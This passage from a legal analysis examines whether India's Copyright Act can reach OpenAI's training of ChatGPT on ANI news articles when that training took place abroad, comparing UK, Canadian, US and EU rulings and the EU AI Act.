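Courts have some freedom in deciding where an act takes place. If an engineer in Bengaluru instructed a rented server in Virginia to copy a million Indian news articles, a judge might hold that the engineer did the copying from India, even though the copies appeared in Virginia. That ruling would be a considerable step, but it would depend on what the engineer did in India and would address the most obvious way to evade Indian law. The same reasoning would not cover a company that ran its crawlers and training entirely from the United States.

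A court would need a rule about foreign copying to cover that company. Parliament has included several rules about conduct abroad in other statutes. The Competition Act, 2002 covers agreements made abroad that seriously harm competition in India. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 covers the processing of personal data abroad if it relates to offering goods or services to people in India. Neither rule would make the law's application depend on where a web page came from.

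Before adopting a test based on access from India, Parliament would have to consider that other countries might do the same. Indian developers that train on American or European websites could then have to follow those countries' copyright laws for copying done in Bengaluru.

These are good reasons to leave an extension of the Act to Parliament. One serious objection is that Parliament may take years, and publishers cannot recover the value of their work in the meantime if foreign copying is free and lawful. But this objection concerns what the law should provide, and it would apply equally to an Indian novel bought and copied in London. Bansal accepts that the Act does not cover that copying.

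The Division Bench cannot leave everything to Parliament, because it has to decide how the existing Act applies when events take place in two countries. Neither of Justice Singh's rulings binds it, and *Blueberry Books* binds it only on the point decided there, that the court could hear the case. The Division Bench could uphold Bansal's refusal to dismiss the training claim before trial and still reject his view that access from India brings the later storage under the Act. The trial judge would then have to find out whether anyone copied ANI's articles in India.

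## How do other countries treat copying that begins in one country and ends in another?

Courts in Canada and the United States generally apply their copyright law only to copies made in their own country, and the British statute has the same limit. Courts in North America and the European Union are more willing to apply local law when a foreign server sends a work to people in their country. The EU has also attached copyright duties to selling AI models there. The closest foreign support for Bansal's reliance on access from India is an Ontario court's ruling, but that court was deciding only whether it could hear the case.

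### Why Getty dropped its training claim

In the British case that Scaria cited to Bansal, the photograph agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to DLA Piper (2025), Getty's claim about training was that Stability had downloaded and stored Getty's pictures on servers or computers in the United Kingdom. Getty had to allege copying there because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives owners exclusive rights over acts done "in the United Kingdom".

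Stability tried to end the claim early by arguing that the training had taken place abroad. In December 2023, Justice Joanna Smith let the claim go to trial because some evidence suggested otherwise and Stability's documents might contain more. The two-judge bench in *Blueberry Books* had similarly refused to decide the question of territory based only on Amazon's version of the facts.

The trial began on 9 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training or development in the UK and abandoned its claim about them. It also dropped its claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion produced.

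Smith gave judgment on the remaining claims in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) on 4 November 2025. The official page for the High Court judgment lists it as [2025] EWHC 2863 (Ch), but the Delhi judgment cites the number of an earlier ruling in the same dispute.

The parties then disagreed about how to dispose of the abandoned claims. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a High Court ruling of 16 December, Smith dismissed the claims but required the order to record that Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions and then abandoned them. She wanted to prevent any suggestion, in the UK or elsewhere, "that the court has actually adjudicated on those claims."

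The case is weak authority for OpenAI because Smith did not decide whether British law could cover training abroad on pictures taken from British websites. Getty's claim depended on copying in the UK and failed for lack of evidence. The Indian Act is also worded differently. Section 14 does not contain the words "in India", and although section 1(2) has a similar effect, it leaves ANI more room to argue about where an act takes place.

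OpenAI can still point out that Getty, a well-funded claimant with specialist lawyers, gave up when it could not prove local copying. This suggests that Getty's lawyers thought an argument based on access was unlikely to succeed. ANI can answer that Getty at least got a trial on where the training took place.

### Can a model trained abroad be an illegal import?

Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stability had brought an infringing article into the UK. British law prohibits importing or dealing in an article that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this rule covered Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

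Smith accepted that a model could in principle be an "article" without being a physical object. But she found that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's pictures, so it was not an infringing copy. In December, she gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and reasonable lawyers could disagree. (CMS says Stability received the permission, but Smith's ruling gives it to Getty.) According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy. Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

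One way a legislature can deal with copying abroad is an import rule like Britain's. A court asks whether the same process would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the UK. The rule can apply wherever the developer trained the model and wherever the pictures came from, as long as someone brings the resulting article into the country.

ANI would have difficulty using such an argument because the Indian definition of an infringing copy doesn't require judges to treat foreign copying as if it had happened in India. ChatGPT also differs from Stable Diffusion, which people in the UK could download. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's models on its own servers and sends users only the answers, so a user in Delhi doesn't import a model.

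### Toronto Star v. OpenAI

The Canadian case is closer to ANI's because it also involves news publishers, web crawlers and OpenAI. The *Toronto Star*, *The Globe and Mail*, the public broadcaster CBC and other news organisations sued in Ontario, alleging that OpenAI had used their reports to train ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the court to send the dispute to the United States. According to CP24 (2025), it said it was not located in Ontario and did no business there, and that the crawling and training had taken place outside the province.

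In November 2025, Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court let the case proceed against six OpenAI companies but not four others. The Canadian copyright lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) explains that she found three links with Ontario: some of the companies did business there, contracts connected with the dispute had been made there, and the publishers had a "good arguable case" that some of the infringement had occurred there. The "good arguable case" standard is low, and a judge applies it to the claimant's allegations.

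The allegations included scraping text from servers in Ontario or elsewhere in Canada, sending it abroad and using it to train models that OpenAI then offered to Canadians. Bansal's chain of events has the same steps. According to the law firm Cassels, Kimmel held that there would be a sufficient connection if the alleged infringement used material "sent (transmitted) from or through Canada (through scraping or training)".

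That is the closest a foreign court has come to Bansal's reasoning, but Kimmel was deciding only whether she had the power to hear the case. OpenAI also argued that the Canadian Copyright Act does not apply to acts abroad. Kimmel declined to rule on that argument because it concerned the merits, and left OpenAI free to raise it later.

The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026), eight days before OpenAI filed its challenge in Delhi. ANI can cite the result to show that another court has agreed to hear such a case, but section 62(2) of India's Copyright Act already allows ANI to sue in India.

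### Why Canadian law may treat the copying differently

Kimmel relied on *SOCAN*, a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada decision about royalties for music sent over the internet. The Supreme Court had held that Canadian law could apply to a transmission with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. To decide whether a transmission had one, a court could consider where the content provider, host server, intermediaries and end user were. A server in Canada could therefore count towards the connection even if the listener was abroad.

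Sookman objects that *SOCAN* concerned the right of communication to the public. Federal courts later held, in *Sirius* (2010) and *Maier Estate* (2024), that the *SOCAN* test does not apply to the right of reproduction. For that right, only the place where someone fixes the copy in material form matters, regardless of where the original is.

It makes sense to treat transmissions and copies differently, because a transmission connects a sender in one country with a recipient in another and can reasonably have two locations, while a copy on a disk in Virginia is only in Virginia. ANI's training claim concerns reproduction, so *Sirius* and *Maier Estate* are more relevant to it than *SOCAN*.

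Sookman notes that on 24 November 2026, Justice Gagné of the Federal Court of Canada struck out *Clare v. Meta*, a proposed class action over AI training. Four authors had sued over Meta's Llama models, and the claim failed because the copying and training had happened in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026).

*Clare* is a better authority for OpenAI than *Getty*, because the judge in *Clare* ruled on the point. The decision also suggests that a court can reject a training claim before trial when the copying was plainly abroad. But it was made by a single judge in another country, and similar suits against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec.

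*Clare* may also not address Bansal's argument. If Meta obtained the Canadian authors' books from pirate collections abroad, as it did with the books in *Kadrey*, it did not fetch them from a Canadian publisher's server. The Toronto publishers allege that OpenAI scraped servers in Canada, so their case more directly tests whether the source of a page matters.

### The American rule on a first infringement at home

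American courts also start from the principle that their copyright law does not apply to acts abroad. They have developed one exception, often called the predicate-act rule. If a defendant completes an infringing act in the United States and then exploits the resulting copy abroad, the owner may be able to recover the foreign profits.

The rule goes back to *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1939), in which a film studio had infringed the copyright in a play. The studio made the film's negatives in the United States and also showed the film abroad. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the playwrights acquired an interest in the negatives as soon as the studio unlawfully made them, so they could claim the profits earned with those negatives in other countries.

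In *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe* (1994), the US federal appeals court for the western states held that a person in the United States does not infringe American copyright by authorising distribution that takes place entirely abroad. The claimants had argued that the defendants infringed by authorising foreign home video sales of the Beatles film *Yellow Submarine* from the United States. The court reasoned that authorising an act infringes only if the act itself would infringe American copyright.

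The decision is a strong argument against Bansal's chain of events. The American statute, like India's section 14, expressly gives the owner the right to authorise copying and other restricted acts, but authorisation in the United States still did not bring distribution abroad under American law. Access seems an even weaker basis for applying a country's law to acts abroad, because neither statute lists it as a restricted act.

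The judges also worried about conflict with other countries. Each member of the Berne Convention protects foreign works under its own law. If the United States applied its law to copying in France, the same copy might be legal under one country's law and illegal under the other's. An Indian court faces the same problem if it applies the Indian fair dealing rule to copying on servers in Virginia, where American fair use already applies.

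Four years later, in *Los Angeles News Service v. Reuters* (1998), the same appeals court allowed recovery for use abroad. The news service had filmed the 1992 Los Angeles riots from a helicopter and licensed the footage to NBC. NBC sent its broadcast to Visnews, a news agency, which copied the footage in New York without permission and sent it to subscribers overseas. The copying in New York was a completed infringement, so the news service could claim for the overseas use that followed. In 2003, the court limited that recovery to the defendants' profits and excluded compensation for the news service's losses abroad.

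### What the American rule would require from ANI

Suppose a crawler working for OpenAI saved 1,000 ANI reports to a disk in Mumbai, and OpenAI then moved them to Virginia for training. If the copying in Mumbai infringed Indian copyright, ANI could ask the Delhi court to follow the American rule and award it a share of the profits from using those copies abroad. The remedy would not be entirely new, because Section 55 of the Indian Act already provides for orders to hand over profits, called "accounts".

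If the crawler was in Virginia and fetched the same reports from ANI's server in Mumbai, OpenAI would have completed no infringing act in India, so the American rule would not help ANI.

The federal appeals court in Chicago applied this condition strictly in *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024). Engineers from the Malaysian office of Motorola, a radio maker based in Illinois, took source code with them when they joined its Chinese competitor Hytera. The court refused copyright damages for Hytera's foreign sales because Motorola had not proved a completed infringement in the United States. American ownership of the code was not enough. Similarly, the fact that ANI is an Indian publisher does not establish where anyone copied its reports.

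Even in the Mumbai example, if Bansal's provisional view of fair dealing also covers the crawler's copy, there is no infringement in India. ANI would then need to win its own appeal on fair dealing before the American rule could help it much.

The rule is also narrower than Bansal's reasoning. It lets a copyright owner recover money earned abroad from an infringement in the United States, but it does not make the later foreign copying an infringement under American law. Bansal's reasoning could allow a court to judge the storage in Virginia under the Indian Act even if the first step, in India, was lawful.

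### Transmissions into and out of the United States

In *Spanski v. Telewizja Polska* (2018), the copyrighted material travelled into the United States. Spanski, a Canadian company, held the exclusive rights to show certain Polish television programmes in North and South America. The Polish national broadcaster was supposed to block viewers there from watching the programmes on its website, but people in the United States could still watch 51 episodes. The broadcaster argued that its conduct had taken place in Poland, where it kept its servers and chose what to put online.

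The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument. American law gives a copyright owner control over public performances, including those transmitted to viewers, and these performances appeared on American screens. The court upheld an award of just over $3 million.

*Spanski* would help ANI's output claim, because OpenAI sends ChatGPT's answers to users in India. It does not help the training claim, because the training copies stay on OpenAI's servers and no member of the public in India sees them.

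American courts have disagreed about transmissions in the other direction. *Allarcom v. General Instrument* (1995) concerned television signals sent from the United States to Canada. The federal appeals court for the western states held that any infringement was complete only when viewers in Canada received the signal, so American copyright law did not apply. In *National Football League v. PrimeTime 24* (2000), PrimeTime picked up the league's broadcasts in the United States and sent them by satellite to subscribers in Canada. The federal appeals court in New York held that American copyright law applied because sending the signal up to the satellite was part of a public performance in the United States.

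*PrimeTime* supports Bansal's refusal to consider only the last step. The viewers were abroad, but the first step counted because it took place in the United States. However, PrimeTime itself sent the signal, without permission, as part of delivering the games to the public. ANI's reports leave ANI's own server with ANI's permission, and if OpenAI later forwards the text from its crawler to private storage, it is not sending the text to the public.

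### Targeting an audience in the European Union

EU law has a more developed rule for cross-border online services. *Football Dataco v. Sportradar* (2012) concerned a database of live data on English and Scottish football matches, such as goals and substitutions. Its owners accused Sportradar of copying the data and supplying it to betting companies that served British customers. Sportradar's servers were in Germany and Austria, and it argued that any infringement could occur only there.

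The EU Court of Justice held that sending the data to users in Britain could also infringe the database right in Britain if Sportradar intended to target people there. It was not enough that people in Britain could access the website. Evidence of targeting could include the choice of British matches, the contracts with betting companies serving Britain and the use of English.

The court's concern about evasion was much like Bansal's. If only the server's location counted, a company could target the British public and avoid British law by putting its server elsewhere. The argument is stronger in *Football Dataco* than in *ANI* because Sportradar was allegedly supplying the protected data to the British market. OpenAI also serves the Indian market, but it does not supply that market with the copies at issue in the training claim.

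The case also concerned the right to make a database's contents available to the public, which the directive treats separately from extracting them. The case does not establish that copying done abroad counts as taking place in Britain whenever the copied material came from Britain.

EU law also distinguishes a court's power to hear a case from the reach of a statute. In *Pinckney v. KDG Mediatech* (2013), a musician living in France sued in France over CDs that an Austrian company had pressed and British companies had sold online. The Court of Justice held that a French court could hear the case if people in France could buy the CDs, but could award compensation only for damage in France.

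### Attaching duties to the sale of AI models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT) in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must respect copyright owners' decisions to opt out of text and data mining.

Recital 106, part of the Act's introductory explanation, says that this duty applies wherever the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that a company should not gain a competitive advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. This concern is close to Bansal's worry about evasion, but the EU made the duty depend on the sale of the model in Europe. A French newspaper's opt-out could therefore matter to a developer that trains its model in Virginia and sells it in France.

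The recital can help explain Article 53 but cannot create a duty by itself. The article requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a developer can argue that this law does not restrict copying in the United States. A regulator could answer that this reading would defeat much of the article's purpose, since many large models are trained outside Europe. The regulator's argument seems stronger for the duty to respect opt-outs, which Article 53 mentions specifically, than for the rest of EU copyright law.

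The European Commission, not the copyright owner, enforces this duty against model providers. The AI Act does not make foreign training a copyright infringement or compensate publishers for it. A similar Indian law might lead model providers to treat ANI's opt-outs better in future, but it would not by itself compensate ANI for past training.

### Like Company v. Google

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google after its chatbot summarised an article about a Hungarian singer's plan to bring dolphins to an aquarium near Lake Balaton. In 2025, a Hungarian court referred the case, C-250/25, to the EU Court of Justice. Its questions cover four points:

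- whether a chatbot communicates a publisher's text to the public when its answer partly matches that text;
- whether training a model on the text involves reproduction;
- if so, whether the exception for text and data mining applies;
- whether the chatbot's provider is responsible for reproduction in an answer when a user has asked about the text.

None of these questions is about where training must take place for EU law to cover it. A ruling that training involves reproduction would therefore not determine which country's law applies to training in the United States. Bansal already accepts that storing works for training is reproduction, so such a ruling would add little to ANI's territorial argument.

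### Which facts are decisive?

The table separates rules about copying from rules about hearing a case, reaching an audience or selling a product. A country can base each kind of rule on a different fact.

| Country and rule | What the rule decides | Decisive fact | Effect on a claim like ANI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: reproduction right | Whether copying infringes British copyright | Place of copying | Fails without a copy made in the country |
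| UK: import rule | Whether an imported article is an infringing copy | Import, under a condition set by statute | Does not fit a model that stays on foreign servers |
| Canada: *Toronto Star* | Whether the Ontario court can hear the case | Several links, including business, contracts and the source of the material | Supports jurisdiction only |
| Canada: *Sirius* and *Maier Estate* | Whether copying infringes Canadian copyright | Place of copying | Fails if every copy is abroad |
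| US: predicate-act rule | Whether the owner can recover foreign profits | Place of the first completed infringement | Requires an infringing copy made in India |
| US: *Spanski* | Whether a transmission from abroad infringes | Place of the audience | Helps the output claim |
| EU: *Football Dataco* | Where an online service infringes the database right | Place of the audience the service targets | Helps the output claim |
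| EU: AI Act | Whether a model provider must follow EU copyright duties | Sale in the EU, under a condition set by statute | Would require new Indian legislation |

Only the *Toronto Star* row mentions the location of the source, as one fact among several. In *SOCAN*, the court also gave it some weight, but for transmissions to the public. If the Delhi judges held that access from India is enough to bring storage in the United States under India's Copyright Act, they would go further than any of these decisions.

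The pattern of foreign decisions weakens the argument that Indian law must rely on access from India to prevent evasion. Under *Spanski* and *Football Dataco*, companies cannot avoid local law through their choice of server, because both decisions apply that law based on what reaches the local public. ANI can already use that approach for ChatGPT's answers. Foreign decisions do not bind the Delhi High Court, and differences in wording between the laws give it some freedom to depart from them.

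The Ontario case could still produce a decision that favours ANI on training. The publishers there may find evidence that OpenAI copied their reports in Canada, or persuade the trial judge to extend *SOCAN* to reproduction. They would then face a fair dealing defence. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) notes that Canadian courts have not yet ruled on fair dealing in a case about AI training.
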